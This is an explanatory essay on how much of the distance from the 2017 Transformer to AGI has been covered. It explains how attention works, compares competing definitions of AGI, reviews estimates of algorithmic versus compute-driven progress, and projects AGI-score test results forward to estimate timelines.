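# How much of the distance from the 2017 Transformer to human-level AGI has been covered, and how much progress remains

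## What is being compared, and why start in 2017?

The Transformer is a design for neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of numbers (parameters) that a computer tunes on examples. Eight researchers working at Google published the design in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. Almost all of today's leading AI systems use a version of it, including the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn by predicting text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which people and which tasks.

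To estimate how much of the distance from the 2017 Transformer to AGI has been covered, we need a starting point, a present position, an end point and a way to measure the distances between them. People usually ask because they want to predict the future, and they draw two opposite conclusions. If most of the distance has been covered, perhaps little progress is left to make, or perhaps AGI is close because the trend that brought AI this far will soon carry it the rest of the way.

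People in the industry already talk in such fractions. In an April 2026 interview, Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman put progress towards AGI at "70-80%". He gave no scale and conceded that drawing the line was, for now, more a "vibe" than science. Five months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI.

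### The design and its first results

Before 2017 the best translation programs mostly used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Attention Is All You Need* that each step has to wait for the one before it, so extra processors do little to speed up training on a long sentence. Attention, a mechanism that lets one position in a text draw directly on another however far away it is, had already been added to recurrent networks. The Google team built a model that used attention without recurrence.

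To process the word "it" in the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired", the program first turns every word in the sentence into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the standard version of the model. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Because nothing else in the design records word order, the program adds to each vector a second one that encodes the word's position. It then multiplies each result by each of three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that position, the key represents the kind available there, and the value is the information itself.

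To update "it", the program compares the query for "it" with the key of every word in the sentence, including "it". It does this by taking a dot product, which means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the results. Suppose the dot products are 24 for "cat", 16 for "tired", 8 for "it" and 0 for each of the other four words. The program divides them by 8, the square root of the number of entries in each vector (64), which gives scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A function called softmax then raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. "Cat" gets a weight of about 59%, "tired" 22%, "it" 8% and the others 3% each. The new vector for "it" is the sum of all seven words' values, each multiplied by its weight, so it now consists largely of information about the cat.

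The program does this for all seven words at once, which fits in one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V are matrices that stack the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key. The division is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without the division, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one word and leave the network with almost no signal to learn from.

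Each attention layer runs eight such calculations, or "heads", side by side. Each head has its own matrices, and different heads can pick up different relations. In the trained network, the team found two heads that apparently linked the word "its" to the thing it referred to. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Six of these layers form an encoder, which processes the source sentence. Six more form a decoder, which produces the translation one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the tokens it has already produced. The decoder's final step gives a probability for every possible next token, as today's language models do for text of any kind.

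Comparing every word with every other takes a lot of computation for long texts, since a thousand words make a million pairs. But the number of steps that must run one after another does not grow with the length of the text, and graphics processors (GPUs) are built to do many small calculations at once. This made the Transformer quick to train. The base model, with 65 million parameters, took 12 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. The big model, with 213 million, took three and a half days and about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

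The big model scored 28.4 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how much a machine translation overlaps with human ones. That was about 2 points above the best earlier result, which came from several models working together. For English to French, the paper's abstract and results table give a score of 41.8, though the running text gives 41.0. Each of these models could only translate in one direction between one pair of languages. The team also trained a separate network to analyse the grammar of English sentences, with good results, and planned to apply the Transformer to images, audio and video.

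The Transformer was introduced in 2017 with a 2-point gain in translation, and that year looks like the start of a history of general intelligence only in retrospect. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks on the way to current language models as neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010 and the Transformer in 2017. Any of these could serve as the starting point. The Transformer is a reasonable choice because today's chatbots all descend from it, and because sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually locate the field's wrong turn there. People who think AGI needs one more advance of the same size also use it as their reference point.

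### From translation to agents

OpenAI took the decoder half of the Transformer, trained it to predict ordinary text instead of translations, and made it larger. GPT-1 had about 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. GPT-3 could attempt a task it had no specific training for if the prompt contained a few examples. In 2022, OpenAI added training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year, five years after the Transformer. The first reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

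Agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks, grew out of the reasoning models. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the December 2025 releases took AI from doing about 20% of a user's tasks to about 80%, though this is an insider's impression rather than a measurement. Fried reported that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, on more than 100,000 GPUs. The 2017 team had used eight much slower ones. Two months after GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described a model that had solved two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

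The 2017 paper covers little of what makes up a 2026 system. The Transformer it describes is a way of arranging calculations. A 2026 system includes a network that still uses attention, several rounds of training with different aims, and what developers call the harness, the software that supplies the model with documents, lets it run programs and feeds the results back. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, since companies often do not disclose the inner workings and a bare model behaves differently from the product. They admit that, awkwardly, the intelligence they ascribe to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The Transformer therefore accounts for only part of the distance AI has covered since 2017.

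### Where the end point lies

Burnell and colleagues trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, published 20 years before the Transformer. Gubrud defined AGI as systems usable in practically any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition required a system to be able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. Current definitions still differ over whether to judge a machine by the work it can do, as Gubrud did, or by what it can learn, as Goertzel did.

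OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This end point is a long way off because machines would have to outperform people, not just match them as most other definitions require, and the wording doesn't exempt jobs such as plumbing or nursing. An exam can't establish that a system meets this definition, because the evidence would have to come from machines actually taking over jobs.

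*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing, including general knowledge, reasoning, hearing and long-term memory storage, and gives each a weight of 10%. A score of 100% is AGI; GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. The definition excludes physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so its target is explicitly human-level rather than "economy-level" AI. Because the weights are equal, a system that could form no lasting memories would lose only ten points, even though it could do few jobs for a week without help.

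Google DeepMind researchers have used three different populations as the standard for human-level AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with the "Competent" level of an earlier Google DeepMind scheme, "Levels of AGI". But according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), "Competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and the median skilled translator translates far better than the median person. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school.

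It also matters whether a system has to reach the median on most abilities or on all of them. Burnell and colleagues profile ten faculties. If these varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to correlate, so the real share is larger, but still well under half. A machine that reached the median on all ten would therefore meet a standard that most people don't.

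**Efficient learning.** François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks new to it, as summarized in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026). According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he reasons that tests measure skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data. By this standard, a model could improve on every existing test and be no closer to AGI if each improvement took as much data as the last. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, argues similarly in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet first.

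Others think AI passed the end point some time ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. His argument separates generality from level of ability. The first large language models were barely articulate, but they were general because they could attempt almost anything one could put into words, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. On this view, AI had covered the whole distance by 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made that case in an essay, and progress since then has been improvement within AGI.

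Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 and several families of AGI definitions. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or learning efficiency. It could not be judged under economic definitions without data on jobs. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the evidence is old by the standards of the field, so these results may not hold today. They differed because the definitions measure different things, which better models will not change.

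### What "most of the distance" depends on

Suppose everyone agreed on an end point. The share of the distance covered would then be a simple fraction:

share covered = (now − start) / (end − start)

The fraction still depends on the units. Suppose one person has seen a video, and the number of viewers doubles every hour. The video has 65,536 viewers after 16 hours and just over a million after 20. On a linear scale, where each additional viewer counts the same, it has covered about 6% of the distance to the 20-hour total by hour 16. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same, it has covered 80%, because 16 of the 20 doublings have happened.

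Both figures are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The logarithmic scale is better for predicting when the video will reach a million, because the remaining 20% will take four hours if the doubling continues. To find how many of the million have yet to see it, use of the linear scale gives the answer directly, 94%. Something can therefore be most of the way to its goal on a logarithmic scale when most of its growth is still to come.

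Changing the start or end point also affects the two scales differently. If the count begins when 1,024 people have already seen the video, the logarithmic share after 16 hours drops from 80% to 60%, while the linear share stays at about 6%. If the target instead moves from a million viewers to a billion, the logarithmic share falls to 53% and the linear share to less than a hundredth of one percent. Starting in 2017 rather than 2010 or 1967 therefore matters a lot on a logarithmic scale and may hardly matter on a linear one, but the choice between a well-educated adult and most of the economy as the end point can matter greatly on both.

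Researchers usually plot computing power and the length of tasks on logarithmic scales and test scores on linear ones, so the same model can look almost finished on one chart and far from it on another. The "Levels of AGI" cannot give a fraction at all, because they are ranks and the steps between them have no defined size. Percentiles of human performance give a score of zero to every system below the weakest person in the sample, so years of early progress would not register. Any single figure also hides differences between tasks. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". A jagged system is past the end point on some tasks and short of it on others.

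Estimating how much progress remains from the distance already covered also requires assuming that progress stops at AGI. Few people who work on AGI think it does. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum that extends well beyond the human level, and Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". If they are right, even a system 99% of the way to AGI, on a scale everyone accepted, could have most of its possible improvement ahead of it.

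## How much of the progress since 2017 came from the Transformer itself?

People who think AGI needs one more advance as large as the Transformer are using the Transformer to measure the remaining distance. This works only if the Transformer produced a jump of some definite size. If AI was already improving steadily before 2017 and kept improving at about the same rate, the Transformer may have been one step among many. Knowing that the field needs one more such step then wouldn't help us much in estimating how much progress remains.

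### What was new in 2017

Most of the networks that the Transformer replaced were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of its running summary it keeps at each word and how much it overwrites. The gates help it retain information for longer, but the summary has a fixed size. The first word of a document can affect the prediction of the thousandth only if some trace of it remains after hundreds of updates, whereas attention lets the network use the first word directly.

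The Transformer's other advantage is parallel training, which takes less time but doesn't reduce the number of operations. A lab can therefore train a larger network in the same number of weeks. Most estimates of the Transformer's value are based on operation counts, so they leave out the benefit of finishing sooner.

Much of the design was older than 2017. The Google team removed recurrence and kept attention, which dated from 2014. Others had already tried self-attention, in which the positions in a text attend to one another. The shortcut connections, which carry a signal past a layer and make deep networks easier to train, came from image recognition. Comparing the Transformer with a plain LSTM therefore counts some of the progress made in 2014 as progress made in 2017.

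### The 2021 debate

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated how abruptly advanced AI would arrive. Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop training on human feedback, expected gradual progress, with any extremely capable AI preceded by a slightly worse one that had nearly as much effect on the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could become dangerous suddenly, answered that a small change in design can produce a large change in ability. His example was DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, which he thought contained very little new technology and still broke the trend in Go performance.

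On language, Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever idea helped more than quadrupling spending on compute. Yudkowsky asked whether the Transformer would have helped that much. Christiano estimated from the 2017 paper's translation results that the Transformer had cut the compute needed by a factor of about 100 for English to German and about 10 for English to French. He accepted this as evidence against his view, though only one data point among many, and predicted that such large gains would become rarer as the field grew. Yudkowsky expected more such gains, and thought AGI would take at least one more big insight and perhaps two to four.

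The factors of 100 and 10 are unreliable. A reader who recalculated them from the paper's results got estimates ranging from no saving to a factor of more than 300, depending on the method. The translation results show that the Transformer was better, but they don't establish how much better.

Christiano's side had better evidence from language-modelling tests, which measure how well a model predicts the next word of a fixed text. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper articles, scores improved at a roughly steady rate, with no apparent jump, from 2014 through 2018, when the first Transformer language models were appearing. Progress may have been somewhat faster after 2017, but the earlier record is too short to be sure.

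The best evidence that much of the progress came from the Transformer itself is a graph that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. It plots prediction error against the number of parameters for Transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Beyond about 100 million parameters, the LSTMs hardly improve, while the Transformers keep getting better. One reader argued that the field would have stalled without the Transformer, because a lab that spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3 would have got little for its money and everyone would have stayed with small networks. But LSTMs with attention were already popular by 2017, and we don't know what else researchers would have tried.

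Christiano replied that the graph didn't show the kind of jump he considered unlikely. Such a jump would require researchers to be working far beyond the size at which the old design stalls, and then to find a new design more than ten times as efficient.

The steady rise in test scores is compatible with the diverging curves, because the scores are plotted against time and the curves against size. If a new design is only slightly better than the old one at first, but its lead widens as training budgets grow, scores would rise smoothly from year to year even as the old design fell far behind.

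### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to settle the matter statistically, with about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's average prediction error L to its number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

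E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the data. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and text, and that this gain grows by a constant percentage each year. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, they could express the gain as compute saved.

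"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given error about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, that reduced the compute needed by a factor of 22,000. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years. Together, the two multiplied effective compute by about 22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied about 58% of that growth and algorithms 42%.

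To isolate the Transformer's effect, the team let the formula lower every Transformer's error by the same extra percentage. The best fit was 4.6%. Because error falls slowly with compute, an older design would have needed 7.2 times as much compute to match that reduction (confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 7.2 is about 20% of the algorithmic progress since 2014, or two years' worth, and about 8% of all the growth in effective compute.

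Ho and colleagues cite a much larger figure for translation. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 recurrent network on English to French with 61 times less compute. That saving also reflects everything else the field had learned in those three years.

The team also compared the rate of algorithmic progress before and after several cutoff years. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but most of the difference disappeared when they moved the cutoff to another year. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, although they could have missed a weaker one with the data they had.

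These estimates assume that all labs have equally good software at any given date, a weakness Ho himself has since described in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Some labs have better methods than others, and if those labs also buy more compute, the statistics can't easily separate the effect of the methods from the effect of the compute. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this, the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

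Another problem with the estimate for the Transformer is that Ho and colleagues' formula gives Transformers the same percentage advantage at every size, whereas the graph from 2020 shows the advantage growing with size. As a result, the estimated saving hardly changes with scale, going from a factor of 6.6 at 10²² operations to 7.2 at 10²⁵.

### A gain that grows with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this directly by training LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. As compute C increased, the avoidable part of the error fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM.

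The small difference between these exponents has a large effect on compute requirements. To halve its avoidable error, a Transformer needs 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times as much compute, while an LSTM needs 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times as much. Each halving therefore multiplies the LSTM's compute disadvantage by about 18.

This is why the size of the Transformer's gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach the weaker of two performance levels, and 29 times as much to reach the stronger. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. At the budgets of 2023 the factor is 352, even for an early Transformer trained with the less efficient balance of parameters and data that was common before 2022. In Epoch AI's illustration, which plots capability against the logarithm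 of compute, an ordinary improvement moves the whole line sideways, whereas the Transformer made it steeper.

Later changes to the design did not have this effect. The slope barely changed when the team put four older components back into a modern Transformer. Altogether, the team could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over a plain LSTM by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from the LSTM to the early Transformer made up 72% of that gain, and another 16% came from the 2022 discovery, known as Chinchilla scaling, that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Everything else the team examined contributed the remaining 12%.

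The Transformer's share of algorithmic progress is 20% in the older study and 72% in the more recent one. Part of the gap comes from the more recent study's smaller total, but most comes from its larger estimate of the Transformer's gain. That gain, a factor of 352, would still be 59% of the older study's total of 22,000 on a log scale.

This kind of gain also makes it impossible to separate the Transformer's contribution cleanly from that of compute. If a rectangle becomes twice as wide and three times as long, there is no single correct answer to how much of the extra area came from the width. Similarly, the gain from the Transformer was so large by 2023 because labs had bought so much compute, and the compute was worth buying because they had the Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives an example using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach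 and colleagues' paper. Algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 as training budgets grew, but the gain would have been 155-fold if budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, with nearly all of it coming from the Transformer.

Measured rates of progress depend on the starting point for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers of one modern type. These models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of a standard Transformer. Someone who measures from before 2017 can therefore find rapid algorithmic progress even in years without new algorithms.

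The direction of this result is better supported than its size. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so applying them to 2023 means extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total of 3,360 could be anything from 485 to 35,860. The comparison also probably exaggerates the Transformer's lead, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, and because a plain LSTM lacks the attention that the best recurrent translators already had. Data from existing models can't yet settle the question either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates efficiency gains from test scores, but it assumes that the gains are the same at every scale because there are too few models to check.

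### What "another Transformer" would be worth

One way to judge these numbers is by how long ordinary growth in compute would take to deliver the same improvement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

| Estimate of the Transformer's gain | Compute saved | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
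| Ho and colleagues, next-word prediction | 7.2× | 1.2 years |
| Hernandez and Brown, translation | 61× | 2.6 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 budgets | 77× | 2.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets | 352× | 3.6 years |

By these estimates, the Transformer was worth between one and four years of growth in compute. That is a lot for a single idea, but a fairly small part of the progress that effective compute measures. On a logarithmic scale, even a factor of 352 is only about a quarter of the 22-billion-fold growth between 2014 and 2023. But the estimates leave out the time saved by parallel training, and much of the growth in compute might not have happened without it.

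"Another Transformer" is therefore a poor unit for the remaining distance, because the value of such an advance would depend on how much compute labs had when they adopted it and how much they added afterwards. It might also be hard to recognise. The original Transformer raised translation scores by 2 points, and a design whose advantage grows with scale can look unremarkable, or even slightly worse than its rivals, in a small experiment.

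### Progress since the Transformer became standard

Nearly all language models released since 2022 are Transformers, so the choice of architecture explains little of the difference between them. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects, to each model's training compute, release date and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the period, used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first year. Methods shared across the industry added the equivalent of another 7.5-fold increase in compute.

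Better methods mattered more for reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on the exam fell by a factor of 50 in about two years. People who follow the price of AI can therefore reach different conclusions about what drives progress than people who follow its best results.

Some of what these studies call algorithmic progress is better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took public Transformer designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two across years. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient, judged by scores on fairly easy questions. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which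 have room to learn from poorer text as well. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure for work on model design, because the main achievement of that work was to make much larger amounts of compute usable. The Transformer's own main achievement could be described in much the same way.

Compute accounts for a smaller share of progress when progress is measured by useful work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) examines how quickly people finish consulting, data analysis and management tasks using successive models. About 56% of the time saved came from greater training compute. The other 44% came from everything else, which includes better methods but also users' growing skill with the tools.

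### What later training added

A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions, because that is a plausible continuation. Training on human feedback teaches it to answer instead. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The smaller model was better at giving people what they had asked for, although it was no more knowledgeable than GPT-3. Tests of next-word prediction don't measure this improvement.

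Reinforcement learning for reasoning changed more. In a typical setup, the model attempts a maths or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct ones more likely. Internet text mostly contains finished answers, so a model learns little from it about how to try an approach, notice an error and start again. Ho and a co-author, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that switching from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost considerably more to run.

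That is slightly more than the factor of 7.2 that Ho and colleagues found for the Transformer. The two figures come from different tests, so they aren't strictly comparable. But if they are roughly right and the Transformer counts as one large step, reasoning probably counts as another. Reasoning was added without replacing the Transformer.

Reasoning training also depended on the progress before it. In 64 attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds once in ten tries will produce about six successes to learn from, while one that succeeds once in a million will almost certainly produce none. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Forethought considers reasoning training probably the largest single leap of the past few years and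 expects its benefit to grow with scale, as the Transformer's did. Small models trained this way level off at a much lower performance than large ones, but nobody has properly measured how the gains depend on model size.

The overall pace of improvement from better software is therefore very uncertain. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year when later training is included. His 80% range is 2-fold to 50-fold.

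## What share of the way to AGI do test scores show?

A test can measure what share of the distance to AGI has been covered if its designers set 100% at AGI or at human performance. Growth in effective compute can't provide that share because nobody knows how much training compute or algorithmic improvement AGI will take. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' "AGI score", which covers ten broad abilities. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, which measure how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems, the best models now score between 95% and 100%.

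### How the AGI score works

Hendrycks and colleagues divided each ability's ten points among narrower skills, many of which have a pass mark. For example, a model gets the two points for common sense only if it scores more than 85% on a set of questions about everyday physics and more than 80% on a set about ordinary moral judgements. In science, it earns one point for a top mark in physics, chemistry or biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary school students take for university credit. Top marks in two or all three subjects earn two points.

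Performance above a pass mark doesn't raise the score either, because the score measures how many ordinary human abilities a system has, not how far it exceeds people in any of them. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so a later model that proves new theorems can't score higher there.

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
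| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just after watching it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a draft read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Describe a historical event without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
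| Vision | Pick out the same shape after a rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 17 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. Another 10 came from vision and hearing, because the version of GPT-4 that the team scored could not process images or sound.

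Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. Users can partly get around this by giving a model a very long prompt, such as all the files of a software project, at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't award points for them. They expect long prompts to fail on tasks that depend on days or weeks of accumulated experience.

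GPT-5 also lost all four points for avoiding made-up facts. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 gave invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of very specific factual knowledge. Khoja also co-authored the AGI score.

The 2017 Transformer could only translate, so it would have scored close to zero. On this scale, AI had therefore covered a little over half the distance to AGI by August 2025.

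It is harder to say where AI stands today. The definition is a list of tasks that people grade by hand, and different graders can give the same system different totals. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### How much the weights matter

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. The underlying theory of human intelligence predates the AI debate, but as Aguilera Briones points out, it doesn't determine how to weight or combine the abilities, so Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose.

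In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that some abilities matter more because others depend on them. For example, a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Reynolds proposes weighting each ability largely by how strongly it correlates with general intelligence in people. Reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed 6%.

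With these weights, GPT-4 scores 30% and GPT-5 scores 64%. GPT-5 scores higher than before because Reynolds gives memory storage a weight of only 7%, despite describing a system without it as missing something essential. Almost everyone can form memories, so correlations among people may be a poor guide to how much a machine loses without that ability.

Fourati questions the averaging itself. A plain average lets a strong ability make up for a missing one, which Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, considers wrong for abilities that depend on each other. Fourati uses a family of averages:

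Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities. The formula gives the ordinary average when p = 1, and as p falls, low scores pull the result down more. For example, a system with only two abilities that scores 90% on one and 10% on the other has an ordinary average of 50%. Its result falls to 30% at p = 0, the geometric mean, and to 18% at p = −1. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

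These low figures come mostly from the zero for memory storage. Any geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with a very small number and gets 16% for GPT-5. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 39%. Fourati also simulates a future model by raising memory storage to 30%, which adds only three points to the plain average but lifts the geometric mean above 50%. By this measure, AI could look far from AGI until someone gives it memory storage that works, and then suddenly look much closer.

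The same test results therefore put GPT-5 anywhere from 24% to 64% of the way to AGI. The most useful figure depends on the work, since lasting memory matters a great deal in most jobs but little for answering separate questions. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could be misleading and recommend reporting the ten scores alongside it.

### When would the score reach 95%?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The score rose by 30 points in those 29 months, or slightly more than one point a month. If it keeps rising at that rate, it will gain the 38 points it needs to reach 95% about 37 months after GPT-5's release, in September 2028.

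But test scores often follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again when only the hardest items remain. A common way to model this is to assume that the odds, rather than the score, grow at a steady rate. The odds are the points a model has divided by the points it lacks. For a score s, written as a fraction, and a time t, the assumption is that

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + bt

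where a and b are constants. The left-hand side is called the log-odds. GPT-4's odds were 27/73, or 0.37, and GPT-5's were 57/43, or 1.33, so the odds grew by a factor of about 3.6 in 29 months. A score of 95% corresponds to odds of 19, another 14-fold increase. At the same rate that takes about 60 months, until August 2030.

Two scores aren't enough to show which forecast is better, because each curve has two constants and can fit any two scores exactly. Even a third score would help little at the moment. For December 2026 the straight line predicts 74% and the log-odds line 73%, and graders might disagree by more than that. The gap grows to about four points by the end of 2027. If GPT-5's true score were 54% rather than 57%, the straight line would reach 95% seven months later and the log-odds line ten months later.

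Extending the lines backwards gives some reason to prefer the S-curve. The straight line falls to zero in January 2021, after GPT-3 appeared, and would give the 2017 Transformer a negative score. The S-curve gives a score of about 2% in mid-2017, which is plausible. But a curve that describes the early years well could still be wrong about the last few points.

The choice of weights changes the dates as well:

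| How the ten abilities are combined | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Straight line reaches 95% | Log-odds line reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, equal weights | 27% | 57% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Reynolds, weights by importance | 30% | 64% | October 2027 | August 2029 |
| Fourati, stricter averages | 7% | 24% | September 2035 | July 2032 |

With Fourati's scores, the log-odds line reaches the target before the straight line does. A line in log-odds is an S-curve when plotted as raw scores, and an S-curve is still steepening at 24%, so it projects faster progress from that point.

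Both lines also treat the total as one quantity, although it is the sum of ten ability scores. Storage, retrieval and speed didn't improve between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and they account for 23 of the 43 missing points. If they stayed where they were, the total couldn't exceed 77%. But progress in one ability can raise scores in others. Khoja and Hiscott note that the best models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they get the puzzles as text, so better vision would probably raise their reasoning scores too.

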